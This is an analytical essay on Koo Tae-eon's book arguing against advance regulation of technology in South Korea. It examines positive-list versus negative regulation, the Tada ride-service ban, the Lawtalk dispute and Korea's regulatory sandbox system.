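# Koo Tae-eon's "The Future Cannot Be Regulated" (미래는 규제할 수 없다) and the case against regulating technology in advance

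## The book, its author and its reception

*The Future Cannot Be Regulated* (미래는 규제할 수 없다) is a Korean-language book about law and new technology by Koo Tae-eon (구태언), a South Korean lawyer and former prosecutor. Koo argues that Korea's habit of allowing only what the law lists holds back new technology. He wants legislators to let firms do anything the law does not forbid. He also wants them to use regulatory sandboxes, which suspend specific rules for a specific firm, for a limited time and under conditions, so that the firm can try out a product.

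There is little reliable information about the book beyond this outline. Its publisher, date, chapter structure and examples are unconfirmed. Koo's career and newspaper writing give a fuller picture of his position, but neither establishes what the book says.

### When and how to regulate

Governments can regulate a product in advance or afterwards. Regulation in advance (*ex ante*) imposes duties or requires permission before the product reaches users or any harm has occurred, for example through a licence or a compulsory safety test. Regulation afterwards (*ex post*) imposes liability, penalties or new rules once harm has appeared. Most countries use both. A car maker, for instance, has to meet safety standards before it sells a car and pay damages if the brakes then fail.

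Regulations also differ in how they treat activities the law doesn't mention. Positive-list regulation allows an activity only if the law names it or an authority has approved it. Negative regulation allows everything except what the law explicitly forbids.

Advocates of negative regulation often conflate the two distinctions. A good example is a policy review by 강, 원 and colleagues (2017), *4차 산업혁명 관련 규제수단 분석 및 발전방향에 관한 정책적 검토*, for the Korea Technology Innovation Society's autumn conference. They present the change they want in a table, with prohibition in principle, regulation in advance and prior permits on one side, and permission in principle, punishment afterwards and later evaluation on the other.

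A positive list always works in advance, since a firm needs a listing or approval before it starts, but negative regulation can work in advance too. For example, a law against storing passwords unencrypted would bind every firm from its first day of business while leaving it free to do everything else. A country could therefore abolish all its positive lists and still regulate a good deal in advance, so an argument against the lists is not by itself an argument against every duty imposed in advance.

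### Koo's career and interests

Koo was a prosecutor specialising in cybercrime, in what was then the Computer Investigation Division. In 2006 he was at Kim & Chang, one of Korea's leading law firms, handling information technology, intellectual property and digital forensics. In 2012 he founded Tech & Law, a specialist firm with clients in fields such as financial technology, digital healthcare, e-commerce and e-sports. By 2023 he was leading the technology, media and telecommunications team at Law Firm Lin. These details come from a profile Asia Economy published that year, *Lin TMT Team "Providing Customized Close Solutions for Complex IT Technology and Regulations"*. Lin dates from 2017 and has more than 180 professionals, according to its entry at GGI, an international network of professional firms. Whether Koo still leads the team is unconfirmed.

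Koo advises the kind of firm that his proposals would help. He told Asia Economy that his team's clients range from large IT companies to small start-ups. The team has worked on applications for licences to handle customers' financial data, advised on the rules for electric scooters, and helped set up companies abroad for initial coin offerings, in which a business raises money by selling new digital tokens. In each case, the client's plans depend heavily on what a regulator will permit.

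Koo has also represented such firms as the head of one. Kim reports in *Korea Startup Forum Launches 'Legal Tech Industry Council'* that in December 2020 the council's members elected Koo, the chief executive of Tech & Law, as one of its two chairmen. The council brought together 20 legal technology start-ups, including Tech & Law, under the Korea Startup Forum, an association of start-ups. Its declared aims included changing the rules of its own industry, and it had a division for "institutional improvement".

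Koo's income doesn't depend only on deregulation, though, because technology lawyers also earn money from complicated rules. *"AI 규제 시장 열린다"…새 먹거리 찾는 로펌, TMT 조직 확대 속도전* (장, 2026) describes Korean law firms enlarging their technology teams because AI and platform businesses have made their clients' regulatory risks harder to manage. If lawsuits replaced licences, such a team would lose some licensing work and gain some litigation, and Koo's team already handles large data-breach cases.

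Koo's experience as a practising lawyer probably shapes his view of regulation more than his fees do. A practising lawyer meets clients whose plans a rule has stopped but seldom meets the customers it has protected, because most of them never learn that they were at risk. Koo's years as a cybercrime prosecutor will have partly corrected this. Still, his cases are better evidence that Korean rules impose costs than that those costs exceed the benefits.

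### The debate over the "fourth industrial revolution"

Koo's book takes up themes that were much debated in Korean policy circles in 2017 and 2018. The debate's slogan was the "fourth industrial revolution", which meant joining machines, sensors and AI into networks that link the physical and digital worlds. *제4차 산업혁명 시대의 신성장 전략과 규제법제* (이, 정 and 이, 2017), a study from the Korea Legislation Research Institute, dates the idea's arrival to the World Economic Forum's meeting at Davos in January 2016. By 2017, many Koreans in business and government saw the revolution as a race that their country was losing, and they blamed regulation.

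강 and colleagues collect figures that were circulating at the time. When the Hyundai Research Institute asked companies why Korea was responding poorly, the most common answer, at 22.3%, was excessive regulation together with a lack of infrastructure. The *Maeil Business Newspaper* polled 256 opinion leaders in the spring of 2017, and 42% named breaking down regulation, for instance through negative regulation, as the new government's top task. The Federation of Korean Industries, a lobby for big business, counted 593 of 1,145 narrowly defined lines of business in which the state restricted entry through a licence, an official designation or a state monopoly.

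Two of these figures are opinions, and the first combines regulation with something quite different. The Federation's count is more substantial, but it covers every kind of barrier to entry and doesn't indicate how many of them guard against a real danger. Together the figures show how widely people shared Koo's diagnosis, but not that it was right.

The remedy was not new either. The government's Regulatory Reform Committee had in effect adopted negative regulation in 2013, but 강 and colleagues judge that it had trouble taking root. President Park Geun-hye's government wanted "regulation-free zones", in which each region would lift the main restrictions on industries of its choice, but the bill lapsed after opposition parties resisted it. During the 2017 presidential election, Moon Jae-in's campaign team objected that loosening rules on medicine, the environment and education could endanger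 citizens' lives and safety, although his side had begun to soften its position by that summer.

The debate led to a compromise in the form of regulatory sandboxes. In *한국형 규제샌드박스 제도 도입경위 및 동향*, 박 counts five laws in the Korean scheme, including an amendment to the general statute on administrative regulation that the National Assembly passed on 28 March 2019. Legislators had agreed to exceptions from the existing rules, a much smaller change than reversing the presumption behind them.

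### Koo's argument in 2017

Koo set out a specific version of his case in a column in the *Electronic Times*, a Korean technology newspaper, on 11 July 2017. Its title translates as "Let us abolish most legal regulation of information security". 강 and colleagues draw on it for a proposal under which the law would require only that companies take appropriate security measures to protect their customers. The company or the market would work out which measures are appropriate. A company that neglected its security would face group lawsuits and damages large enough to ruin it, a risk few companies would accept.

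Koo keeps only the general duty in advance and removes the detailed instructions beneath it. The scheme depends mainly on what courts do afterwards.

Some invented numbers show when that would work. Suppose a data breach would cost a company's customers 10 billion won, and a security measure costing 1 billion won would cut the chance of a breach from 20% to 5%. The measure prevents an expected loss of 1.5 billion won, so a company that must pay for the whole loss will buy it even if the state doesn't require it. But if the company owns only 2 billion won, it can't lose more than that. The measure then saves it an expected 0.3 billion won, so it will do better by not buying it. The same is true of a rich company if only a fifth of the victims sue. Damages therefore work best against large firms with many determined claimants. They are least effective against small new firms, which advocates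 of negative regulation most want to set free. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but it is also a form of regulation in advance.

Koo would presumably reply that detailed rules have their own failures, and there is some evidence for this. Korean law used to require people to use an officially accredited digital certificate for electronic financial transactions. After the requirement ended, companies offering various other methods of authentication appeared, and 강 and colleagues take this as good proof that regulation obstructs progress in security. The case is a reasonable example of what happens when the state makes everyone use one technology, but it is weaker support for any broader claim. Figures on fraud before and after the change would be needed to show that the new suppliers improved security. A rule requiring a certain level of protection, by any method, would also have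 applied in advance without shutting those companies out.

### Three readings of the title

The title can be read as at least three claims, each of which needs different evidence. It may mean that lawmakers cannot foresee technology, that they cannot stop it, or that they should not try.

Koo's complaint about lists depends on the claim about foresight, because a list that legislators draw up today will not contain a product invented next year. In the 2017 column he relies on the more modest claim that companies are better placed than the legislature to choose their own security measures. That can be true even where nothing is hard to predict. 김 (2025) makes a related argument in *빠른 추격자에서 혁신 선구자로*, a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. 김 holds that Korea's restrictive system was useful in its manufacturing era but has since become an obstacle.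 This may be because a country that is catching up can base its lists on what the leaders have already built, while a country at the front has no such examples.

The most literal reading, that lawmakers cannot stop technology, is also the least plausible. The 2017 column contains no such claim, and the claim fits badly with the book's thesis, since Korea's lists would do no harm if the law could not stop new technology. The law evidently can stop some things. Korea's passenger transport law bans private cars from carrying passengers for payment, and 강 and colleagues note that it had driven out Uber's service long before they wrote. A narrower version of the claim holds for businesses that can move. A national legislature can keep a product out of its own country without preventing its development elsewhere, and 김 says that Korean rules are pushing blockchain and cryptocurrency companies abroad.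 This version has much less force for a taxi service or a hospital, which must be where its customers are.

In the column, Koo's position on whether lawmakers should try is milder than the title of his book suggests. He would replace "most" of the rules in one field with a general duty and heavy damages, which is an argument about the form and timing of regulation. It is unconfirmed whether he extends this argument in the book to fields where the harm is physical. 강 and colleagues, who share his general outlook, report calls for caution where health, life or the environment is at stake.

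The third claim does not follow from the first. If legislators cannot foresee next year's products, they cannot foresee next year's dangers either, so a list of prohibitions will go out of date just as a list of permissions will. Until somebody amends the law, an outdated positive list keeps out useful products, and outdated negative regulation lets in harmful ones. Which error is worse depends on how long the amendment takes and whether money can repair the damage done in the meantime. The answer may well favour Koo when the harms are a delayed payment app and a leaked password, but it may not when the product is an untested medical device.

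### Reception

No independent review, scholarly discussion or parliamentary use of the book has been found, so any statement about its influence would be a guess.

There is a little more evidence about Koo himself, though some of it is publicity. Asia Economy introduces him as one of Korea's leading experts on IT law, but in a flattering profile of his team that uses the firm's own photograph and ends with Koo calling the team the country's best. The citation by 강 and colleagues is stronger evidence. Most of them worked at publicly funded research institutes, and they took up his column within months of its publication. But they adopted his reasoning without testing it, and they give no figures on how often Korean companies lose customer data or what the courts have made them pay.

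The argument has outlasted the debate of 2017 and 2018. 김 called in 2025 for a change to negative regulation. Financial News reported in *"If TADA Had Succeeded"... Korea Startup Forum Looks Back on 10 Years* (2026) that the Forum's leaders were still demanding regulatory change at its tenth anniversary in September 2026. Neither is evidence of Koo's influence. Start-up founders had their own reasons to want looser rules, and the Forum is the parent body of the council that Koo helped to lead.

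## Does positive-list regulation hold back new technology?

Under a positive list, the legislature bans a whole kind of business, such as carrying passengers for money, and then sets out the licences and exceptions under which a firm may do it. Negative regulation also consists of bans, so the two differ partly in breadth. A rule against unlicensed paid transport specifies what is forbidden, as negative regulation does, but it covers so much that only the listed exceptions remain legal.

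Describing regulation in these terms is a Korean habit. Kim Yu-jin (2022), a management scholar at Sogang University, suggests in *규제방식이 창업기업의 진입 및 혁신에 미치는 영향* that the terms came from trade law, where negotiators list either the goods an agreement covers or the goods it leaves out. Korean statutes use other words, such as licence, permit, registration and notification. In *사업규제의 유형*, 정태용 complains that the same word means different things in different laws. A start-up that only has to notify an office can usually begin at once, whereas one that needs a licence has to wait for a decision and may be refused.

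### How a licensing law treats a new service

The Passenger Transport Service Act is the standard example. It requires passenger transport businesses to have a licence from the transport minister and bars car-rental companies from carrying passengers for payment. As an exception, private car owners may charge people who share their journey to work. Rental companies could also find drivers for anyone hiring a van with 11 to 15 seats, until an amendment passed in 2020 took effect.

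Suppose a firm had launched an app in 2018 that let people order a ride in a rented saloon car with a driver. The firm had no taxi licence, and such licences were expensive and limited in number. The ban on carrying paying passengers in rental cars applied, and no exception covered saloons, so the service would have been illegal however safe it was.

If the firm had matched commuters with private car owners instead, the legality of its service would have depended on what counts as commuting. One driver, fined 700,000 won for giving paid lifts in his own car, complained that the commuting exception was unclear. The Constitutional Court unanimously upheld the exception in 2021, as Baek reports in *'Paid Carpooling for Commuting Only' Legal Provision*. A firm that relies on such an exception may not know whether it is breaking the law until a court decides.

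### The constitutional default

A business is legal in Korea unless a statute restricts it, so Korean law as a whole is not a positive-list system. Article 15 of the constitution guarantees freedom of occupation, which includes the right to carry on the occupation one has chosen, as 권건보 (2018) explains in *직업의 자유에 관한 헌법재판소 판례의 주요 법리 분석*. The state can restrict that freedom only by statute. Article 4 of the Framework Act on Administrative Regulations likewise forbids agencies to limit people's rights or impose duties on them without a basis in law.

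Two figures from advocates of deregulation support the same conclusion. By the Federation of Korean Industries' count, nearly half of all lines of business have no such restriction on entry. 김 concedes in the report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) that Korea's overall score on the OECD's index of product market regulation is close to the average for member countries. Korea is well behind best practice on seven of the index's 15 sub-indicators, but best practice is a demanding standard.

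The claim that Korea has a positive-list system is therefore shorthand for particular licensing laws and the way officials apply them. Kim Yu-jin offers a plausible reason for officials' caution. An official who relaxes a rule may be blamed if an accident follows, so old rules stay in place and exceptions to them accumulate.

Officials can also restrict firms without a basis in statute, through guidance or pressure that is binding in practice. Koreans call this shadow regulation. 성승제 (2019) examines it in *그림자규제의 책임관리를 위한 법제 개선방안 연구*, a study for the Korea Legislation Research Institute. Banks and insurers obey such guidance because they fear that the supervisor will otherwise punish them under a broad provision, such as the duty to maintain internal controls. A reform that began in 2014 cut about 700 pieces of financial guidance to 46 and banned oral instructions.

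According to 김, no statute stopped banks from opening the real-name accounts that companies needed to trade cryptocurrency, but the financial authorities told the banks not to open them. In February 2025 the regulator announced that it would allow the accounts in stages. Replacing positive lists with negative ones would not have helped these companies, because the authorities had blocked the accounts without a statute.

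Some objections to shadow regulation deserve less sympathy than others. In 2013 the Financial Supervisory Service summoned the heads of insurance companies and demanded quarterly plans for reducing customer complaints. Insurance had produced 48,471 complaints the year before, just over half of all those about financial services. The Federation of Korean Industries cited the episode as an example of "invisible regulation". 성승제 argues that the federation's campaign distorted the concept and made people forget what the insurers had done. The supervisor had good reason to act, but a published rule would have been a better way to do it.

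### Testing the argument

Koo and others argue that positive lists lead to lost innovation because new products fall outside old legal categories, and anything outside those categories is forbidden. The resulting delay, they argue, makes firms lose a lead that they cannot recover.

New products often fit old categories badly, especially when an app combines two businesses that the law treats separately, but some of the usual examples are not cases of this. Kim Yu-jin treats the dispute over Modamoda, a shampoo that gradually dyes hair, as a problem of positive regulation. The food and drug ministry objected to an ingredient that it considered harmful, and the maker replied that the shampoo touches the scalp only briefly and that other countries allow it. But banning a named ingredient is how a negative list works, and the dispute was about whether the ingredient was dangerous.

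The claim that anything unlisted is forbidden is true of licensing laws such as the transport Act. Elsewhere, it is usually unclear whether an unlisted activity is legal. This uncertainty hurts firms, because investors avoid those whose founders may face prosecution, but it does less harm than a ban and has different remedies, such as quick and binding rulings on what the law allows.

The claim about a lost lead has the least support. 김 relies on the example of cryptocurrency. Korean exchanges handled an average of 14.9 trillion won a day in November 2024, against 9.9 trillion on the main stock market, yet few Korean firms do much beyond running an exchange. But 김 doesn't count the firms that have left for places such as Dubai and Singapore, or separate regulation from other reasons for leaving, such as tax. By 김's own account, Korea also grew rich as a "fast follower", so a country can succeed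 without being first. Being first matters most where a service becomes more valuable as more people join it. Even then, a Korean firm doesn't lose its home market to a foreign rival that the same law keeps out.

### What researchers have measured

Kim Yu-jin, like 김, thinks that Korea's rules have outlasted the export economy they were made for. Organised incumbents can keep outdated rules in place because each stands to lose much more from a change than any single consumer would gain. The paper supports this with Korean cases and a review of existing studies. Kim Yu-jin recommends gradual change, without calling for positive regulation to be abolished, and acknowledges that the paper offers no empirical proof of its own.

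The studies in the review are mostly foreign, and they measure barriers to entry in general. Klapper and colleagues (2006) found that entry rules in Europe reduced the number of new firms, made the average entrant larger and slowed the growth of established firms. Bailey and Thomas (2017) followed industries over time, which helps separate the effect of regulation from fixed differences between industries. They found fewer new firms and less hiring where regulation grew. Together, these studies are reasonable evidence that barriers to entry keep firms out.

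They provide less evidence about innovation. When Portugal made it cheaper to start a company, Branstetter and colleagues (2014) found that the extra firms were mostly small, in low-technology industries or started by people with little schooling, and many closed within two years. Kim Yu-jin fairly replies that a founder's skill at dealing with regulations is a poor guide to the quality of the product. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that every firm kept out by regulation would have been innovative.

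The closest thing to a Korean test concerns medicines. In 2006 the government switched from a negative list to a positive list for deciding which drugs the national health insurance would pay for. Ha and colleagues (2011) compared applications before and after the switch and found that total applications fell in 2007 and 2008. Applications for drugs based on new substances fell by about half, far more than those for modified versions of existing drugs.

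This suggests that a positive list may hold back new technology, since the more innovative products dropped out. But the list governed who paid for a drug, and companies could still sell unlisted drugs. The government had made the change to control spending, so fewer applications for expensive drugs may mean that the policy worked. The study also didn't measure research, and Korean insurance rules probably have little influence on what multinational companies develop.

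*From Fast Follower to Innovation Leader* (2025), the English original of 김's report, makes a bolder claim, that positive regulation and shadow regulation together are stifling Korean innovation and letting China race ahead. ITIF campaigns for lighter regulation, and its president, Atkinson (2021), urged Korea in the *Korea Times* to presume that new technologies are beneficial unless someone shows otherwise. That is no reason to dismiss the report, but its numbers need care. Its summary credits regulatory modernisation with a trillion-dollar gain in GDP that the consulting firm McKinsey thinks possible by 2040. But 김 later explains that the gain would require doubling the productivity of small and medium-sized firms and creating more globally competitive companies, which involves much more than regulation. The report's figures on the time that firms lose to compliance and permits come from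 France, Germany and the Netherlands rather than Korea.

No study in this literature estimates how much innovation Korea's positive lists have prevented. Advocates mostly rely on a few well-known cases. Speakers at a May 2025 seminar held by the free-market institute 자유기업원 cited the ride service Tada and the lawyer-search service Lawtalk, which are also central to Kim Yu-jin's paper.

### Tada

Tada began operating on 8 October 2018. A passenger ordered a ride through an app from VCNC, a subsidiary of the car-sharing company SoCar, and a driver arrived in one of SoCar's 11-seat vans. Legally, the passenger was renting the van and the company was finding them a driver, which the exception for large vans allowed. Prosecutors calculated that Tada had earned some 26.8 billion won from about 1,500 vans by July 2019, according to 한국법률일보, a Korean legal news site.

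Taxi drivers regarded Tada as an unlicensed taxi company. They rallied outside the National Assembly on 23 October 2019, members of parliament introduced a bill to narrow the exception, and prosecutors charged the heads of SoCar and VCNC. On 19 February 2020 a Seoul court acquitted both men. It accepted that customers were renting vans, and noted that Tada served only registered members who had booked and could not pick up passengers who hailed it on the street. Jeong reports in *Taxi Industry Condemns Court Ruling on 'Tada Not Guilty'* that four taxi organisations responded by demanding that parliament pass the bill at once.

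Parliament did so on 6 March, by 168 votes to 8 with 9 abstentions, as Lee (2020) reports in *'Tada Ban Law' Finally Passed in National Assembly Plenary Session*. Under the amendment, a rental company could supply a large van with a driver only for tourism, and only if the hire lasted at least six hours or began or ended at an airport or port. The ban had an 18-month grace period, but Tada closed its main service on 11 April 2020.

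Tada's operator then argued before the Constitutional Court that the ban violated passengers' freedom of choice and its own freedom to do business. The court unanimously rejected the complaint on 24 June 2021. It held that Tada had duplicated the taxi business without being subject to the same regulation, and that the state could return the exception to its original purpose of helping tourists (Baek, 2021, *Constitutional Court Rules "Passenger Transport Act Banning Tada Is Constitutional"*). On 1 June 2023 the Supreme Court made the acquittals final. The two rulings are compatible because the criminal courts applied the old law, while the Constitutional Court decided whether parliament could change it.

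김 tells this story less accurately. According to the ITIF report, parliament passed the ban unanimously, but 17 members voted against or abstained. The report also appears to place the ban after three courts had found Tada legal, when only one court had ruled by then. 김 uses the case to illustrate how new rules can ban an innovation retroactively, but the ban applied only to the future.

The Tada case shows that an organised industry can defeat a popular competitor, but it is weaker evidence against positive lists. Tada claimed 1.7 million users, and the Fair Trade Commission had objected to the ban, but the taxi drivers had more at stake and an election was approaching. Tada was legal under the old law because the list contained an exception, which parliament then removed. Under negative regulation Tada would not have needed an exception, but parliament could have banned it just as easily.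 Uber, which the same Act had already driven out, is a better example of the list itself blocking a service.

The 2020 law also created new categories. The law firm Bae, Kim & Lee explains in *Korean transportation law amended to open way for taxi hailing platform businesses* (2020) that a company could now run a ride service with rented cars and freelance drivers if it obtained a licence and paid into a public fund. Tada would probably have qualified, but the cost was a problem. 이승혁 (2020), a lawyer at Shin & Kim, estimates in *타다 등 모빌리티 서비스와 택시업계의 분쟁* that contributions would come to about 70 million won a vehicle, or roughly 100 billion won for a fleet of Tada's size. Choi, speaking for the Korea Startup Forum in *Conditions for 'Mobility Innovation'*, objects that the state still decides how many vehicles each company may run. This is a fair complaint, but it concerns quotas and fees,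 which remained after the new category was added to the list.

Tada's supporters believe the damage went well beyond one company. According to Financial News, Kim Bong-jin, the Forum's first chairman, said in September 2026 that self-driving cars might have reached Korea sooner had Tada succeeded. He also described a psychological barrier among founders since the ban. The second claim could be tested by comparing investment in similar start-ups before and after March 2020, but nobody appears to have done this.

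### Lawtalk

Lawtalk helps people find a lawyer and compare lawyers' specialities. Kim Yu-jin writes that the service began in 2012 and that the Korean Bar Association reported it to the authorities in 2015, 2017 and 2021, accusing it of breaking the law on attorneys. The authorities cleared it after the 2015 complaint. In 2021 the association changed its advertising rules to bar its members from joining Lawtalk.

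Lawtalk was held back by the legal profession's own rules and the cost of repeated legal disputes, not by a legislature leaving it off a list of permitted activities. A general change to negative regulation would help in such cases only if it also limited what professional bodies may forbid their members to do. Competition law may be a more direct remedy.

It is unconfirmed whether Koo's book discusses either case, and the book's date is uncertain. Tada did not exist until October 2018, so his 2017 column could not have covered it, and neither could the book if it came out before then. Lawtalk's first dispute was early enough for the column or the book to cover, but the 2021 rule came too late for both. By then Koo had his own interest in such disputes, as co-chairman of an association of legal technology start-ups.

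### The case for prior approval

Approval in advance makes most sense where a mistake would be severe and irreversible. Kim Yu-jin gives the example of clinical trials. Regulators require specific tests before a company gives a new drug to people, because withdrawing it afterwards doesn't help those it has already injured. Products that look harmless can also be dangerous, and Kim mentions a humidifier cleaner that permanently damages people's organs. In South Korea, disinfectants for household humidifiers caused fatal lung disease before the government withdrew them in 2011.

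Licensing also protects customers who can't judge a service for themselves. A taxi passenger knows nothing about the driver, but the state can check drivers in advance. Asia Economy's *Relaxation of Personal Taxi Transfer Criteria Leads to Younger Taxi Drivers* describes a rule that buyers of private taxi licences must have gone five years without an accident and taken a course in traffic safety. *Taxi Driver Qualification Revocation for Juvenile Sex Offense Conviction Ruled Constitutional* reports that in May 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously upheld, on public safety grounds, a law that revokes the qualifications of taxi drivers convicted of sexual offences against minors. These are good reasons to vet every driver, including those who work through an app, but they don't justify limiting the number of vehicles.

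Another defence of the limit is fairness to people who paid for a licence. A taxi driver who spent tens of millions of won on one relied on the state to keep its value up by restricting competition. If the state suddenly lets others do the same work without a licence, the driver bears the cost of a change that benefits everyone else. But this is an argument for compensation, which doesn't require keeping newcomers out. The 2020 law makes new firms fund it through contributions. 이승혁 would let the market grow first, then use part of the profits to support taxi companies and help drivers change jobs. That would be easier on start-ups, which often lose money for years, but taxi drivers would have to trust that the profits will come.

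## Negative regulation and regulatory sandboxes as remedies

Koo's book recommends two remedies, negative regulation and regulatory sandboxes. His 2017 column proposed something close to negative regulation: a general duty to keep data secure, backed by heavy damages. Korea has since adopted negative regulation as a principle and built a large sandbox system. It is unconfirmed whether Koo has judged the results.

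### What negative regulation requires

Negative regulation, which permits whatever the law doesn't forbid, is different from deregulation, which removes restrictions. Suppose one city allows only delivery robots under 100 kg, but lets them use every pavement. Another city allows any robot but bans them near schools and stations, after dark, in the rain and on pavements narrower than three metres. The second city has negative regulation, yet most robot firms would rather work in the first. The second city's approach helps mainly when somebody builds a robot that the rules didn't foresee. A 120 kg robot could start work there at once, subject to the bans, while the first city would have to change its weight limit.

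Negative regulation needs clear prohibitions, because a firm that can't tell whether a ban covers its product is not much freer than one waiting for a licence. Precise bans go out of date sooner than general ones, though. According to Park (2020), in *Directions towards the Improvement of Regulatory Legislation on New Technologies and Industries*, laws written in general terms can cover products that nobody foresaw, but they make official decisions harder to predict and leave room for arbitrary or corrupt interpretation.

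Victims must also be able to enforce liability, and regulators must learn of harm quickly. If a product injures one in 10,000 of its 500,000 users each month, that is 50 people. It will have injured 100 people if the regulator acts after two months and 1,200 if the regulator acts after two years. The humidifier disinfectants that the Korean government withdrew in 2011 had been on sale since 1994.

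Park also points out that if a new product does harm and the public turns against it, the legislature may ban it after firms have invested in it. Park therefore prefers to permit and regulate in steps, and to require proof of safety first where serious and irreversible damage is quite likely.

### "Permit first, regulate later"

Korea had a principle of this kind before 2019. A 2014 law on information and communications technology (ICT) required the state to permit new services in principle, provided they broke no existing law. This condition removed most of the effect, because a firm whose service is already legal has little need for the principle.

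The 2019 amendment to the Framework Act on Administrative Regulations extended the idea to new technology in general, under the name "permit first, regulate later" (우선허용·사후규제). Officials drafting rules for new products must first consider permissive ways to write them, such as listing only what is forbidden, defining a product broadly enough to include later versions, or imposing duties only after launch. They must also look for ways to rewrite existing rules along these lines.

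The amendment doesn't require officials to choose any of these methods. It also doesn't repeal any licensing laws, so firms still need the licences those laws require. 박, a lawyer at the firm Shin & Kim, describes the new provisions as purely declaratory. They may help an official who already wants to write a permissive rule, but they give a firm little basis for challenging an official who doesn't.

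### How a sandbox works

박 traces the regulatory sandbox to Britain, which introduced it for financial services in 2015. Singapore and Japan followed on a limited scale. The Korean scheme has five laws. The Framework Act sets out the general principle, and the other four create sandboxes for ICT, industrial products, regional zones and finance. The National Assembly passed the ICT, industrial and regional laws in September 2018 and the financial law that December. The government has since added more sandboxes, and eight now operate under six ministries.

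A firm that isn't sure whether a rule applies to its product can first ask for rapid confirmation. The ministry running the sandbox asks the ministries responsible for the rules and passes on their answers. In August 2026 the science ministry began offering 300 firms an AI tool that searches for the relevant rules and permits (안, 2026, *ICT 규제샌드박스 규제 신속 확인 서비스 개시*). The tool should save firms some legal work, but its results are not official rulings.

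If a rule does stand in the way, the firm can apply for a temporary permit or a demonstration exemption. A temporary permit allows it to sell a market-ready product when the law is unclear or has no suitable standard, but the firm must submit evidence that the product is safe. A demonstration exemption allows a limited test of a product that is not ready for the market, even if existing law forbids it. The exemption requires less evidence, but officials supervise the test.

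The science ministry runs the ICT sandbox. In a regional zone, the mayor or governor reviews a firm's request for a demonstration exemption and takes it to the ministry for small businesses. Approval in the financial sandbox is called designation as an "innovative financial service". A firm with this status must submit three progress reports and warn customers that the service is on trial and may involve unforeseen risks.

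Approval usually lasts two years, and the firm can extend it once. If the legislature changes the law in the meantime, a firm with a temporary permit must apply for a full licence straight away. If the law is still the same after four years, the firm has to close the business and loses what it has invested. 박 defends the limit on constitutional grounds, arguing that officials who could suspend a statute indefinitely would in effect have the power to repeal it, which belongs to the legislature. This is a good argument for some limit, though it doesn't settle how long the limit should be. The government planned longer periods and shorter reviews from 2026, according to Asia Economy's *Regulatory Sandbox Accelerated and Startup Criteria Eased*.

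The sandbox laws also deal with firms that can't pay for the harm they cause. An early bill would have made firms liable even when they were not at fault. Legislators judged this too harsh and chose a milder rule, under which a firm is liable unless it proves that it did not cause the harm intentionally or negligently. In return, firms must buy liability insurance, so a customer injured in a sandbox trial may be better protected than a customer of an ordinary start-up. Sandboxes therefore provide much of what negative regulation needs, including enforceable liability and an official watching for harm, but they cover only firms that first obtain permission.

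### One product from application to licence

KT Skylife, a satellite broadcaster, had a service called DCS that sent satellite television to homes over internet lines, so viewers did not need a dish. The broadcasting law treated satellite and internet services separately. KT Skylife applied under the 2014 ICT law, an early version of the sandbox.

Under that law, only a product's developer could apply for a temporary permit, and the ministry could grant one only if no other ministry claimed responsibility for the product. Hardly any product met this condition, and 박 counts four permits from 2015 to 2017. The other three went to a Bluetooth weighing scale and two fire-safety systems.

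KT Skylife received its permit on 5 November 2015. Permits then lasted one year and could be extended once. The National Assembly amended the broadcasting law, and the company obtained a full licence in October 2016, before the permit's first year was over.

A sandbox is meant to end this way, but the outcome depended on the legislature acting within months, and a longer wait would have been harder for a small firm to survive. Lucentblock, a start-up that lets people buy shares in individual buildings, entered the financial sandbox in 2021. Yun (2026) reports in *Care Robots* that the company had to extend its exemption because the permanent rules were late.

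### The official numbers

The government had approved 227 projects across all sandboxes by April 2020, and over 1,000 by July 2023. A more recent total is unconfirmed. Asia Economy's *Regulatory Sandbox Approvals Surpass 1,000 Cases... Attracting 18 Trillion Won in Investment* also reports that the approved companies had gained about 600 billion won in sales and 14,000 jobs. The government's 2022 white paper, *신기술이 빛을 보게 하다*, reports 4.8 trillion won of investment and 150 billion won of extra sales for the first three years.

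In both sets of figures, investment is about 30 times the increase in sales, so investors were mostly paying for growth they hoped would come. The totals don't show how much the same companies would have raised without the sandbox.

Many approved products reach customers. In the ICT sandbox, firms had launched 103 of 156 approved projects by September 2021, according to Lim's *Ministry of Science and ICT Approves 156 Projects Following ICT Regulatory Sandbox*. The approvals consisted of 59 temporary permits and 97 demonstration exemptions.

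Changes in the law have been slower. By April 2020 the government had completed changes for nine of the 227 projects and partly completed them for another 18, according to Lee's *Acceleration of 'Regulatory Sandbox' Legal Revisions... 9 Completed, 64 in Preparation*. After three years the figure was 129 out of more than 600, or about a fifth, according to *What has changed in our daily life in the regulatory sandbox* on the government site smartcity.go.kr. Some delay is natural, because officials want to see the results of a trial before they change a rule. But under the original limits, a firm that entered in 2019 could stay in the sandbox only until 2023.

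Sandbox applications and approvals have fallen recently. Yun reports that applications to the ICT sandbox fell from 110 in 2024 to 67 in 2025, with 33 in the first seven months of 2026. The science ministry granted 51 permits and exemptions in 2024, 45 in 2025 and only eight by July 2026. Securities firms obtained 13 designations in the financial sandbox from January to September 2026, 80% fewer than a year earlier. 노 (2026), in *증권가 혁신 실험 뜸해졌다···샌드박스 지정 1년 새 80% 급감*, attributes the drop among securities firms to delayed laws on digital assets and a growing belief that a successful trial does not lead to entry into the regular market.

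Yun also reports that new projects seeking regulatory change for AI and similar technology rose from four to 12 in a year. This makes it unlikely that applications fell because fewer firms need help.

### Permission to avoid a permission

A firm that wants to use a sandbox still has to apply, provide evidence and wait, so Park treats the sandbox as a way around the obstacles in a positive-list system. Others call it a kind of negative regulation, because permission comes before the permanent law. Park's view is more convincing, since a firm that never applies, or that officials turn down, remains under the old ban.

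Sandbox applicants can wait a long time. The ICT law requires a result within 30 days of an application, but the 30 days exclude the consultations beforehand. Yun describes a start-up that applied in May 2026 to test an AI care robot and was still in preliminary talks four months later. Officials could not decide whether the robot was a medical device or a welfare device. KT, a much larger company, waited over a year for ministries to agree on a telephone service that used its mobile network.

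In 2024 the government expanded a "planned" sandbox, in which officials choose the projects and then recruit companies to carry them out (Asia Economy's *Government Officially Launches 'Planning-Type Regulatory Sandbox' for Task Discovery*). Officials may be able to test a whole group of related rules this way, but the approach relies on their foresight, which advocates of negative regulation doubt.

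Exemptions also apply only to named firms, so a competitor with the same idea needs its own. Yun reports repeated approvals for urban storage services and for electronic voting at redevelopment association meetings. Critics say firms are using the sandbox to copy services that have already been approved. This criticism seems misplaced, because a second firm cannot legally offer the service without its own exemption until the legislature changes the rule. The financial law goes further by offering an exclusive right to operate an innovative service, which may reward the first firm but creates a new incumbent.

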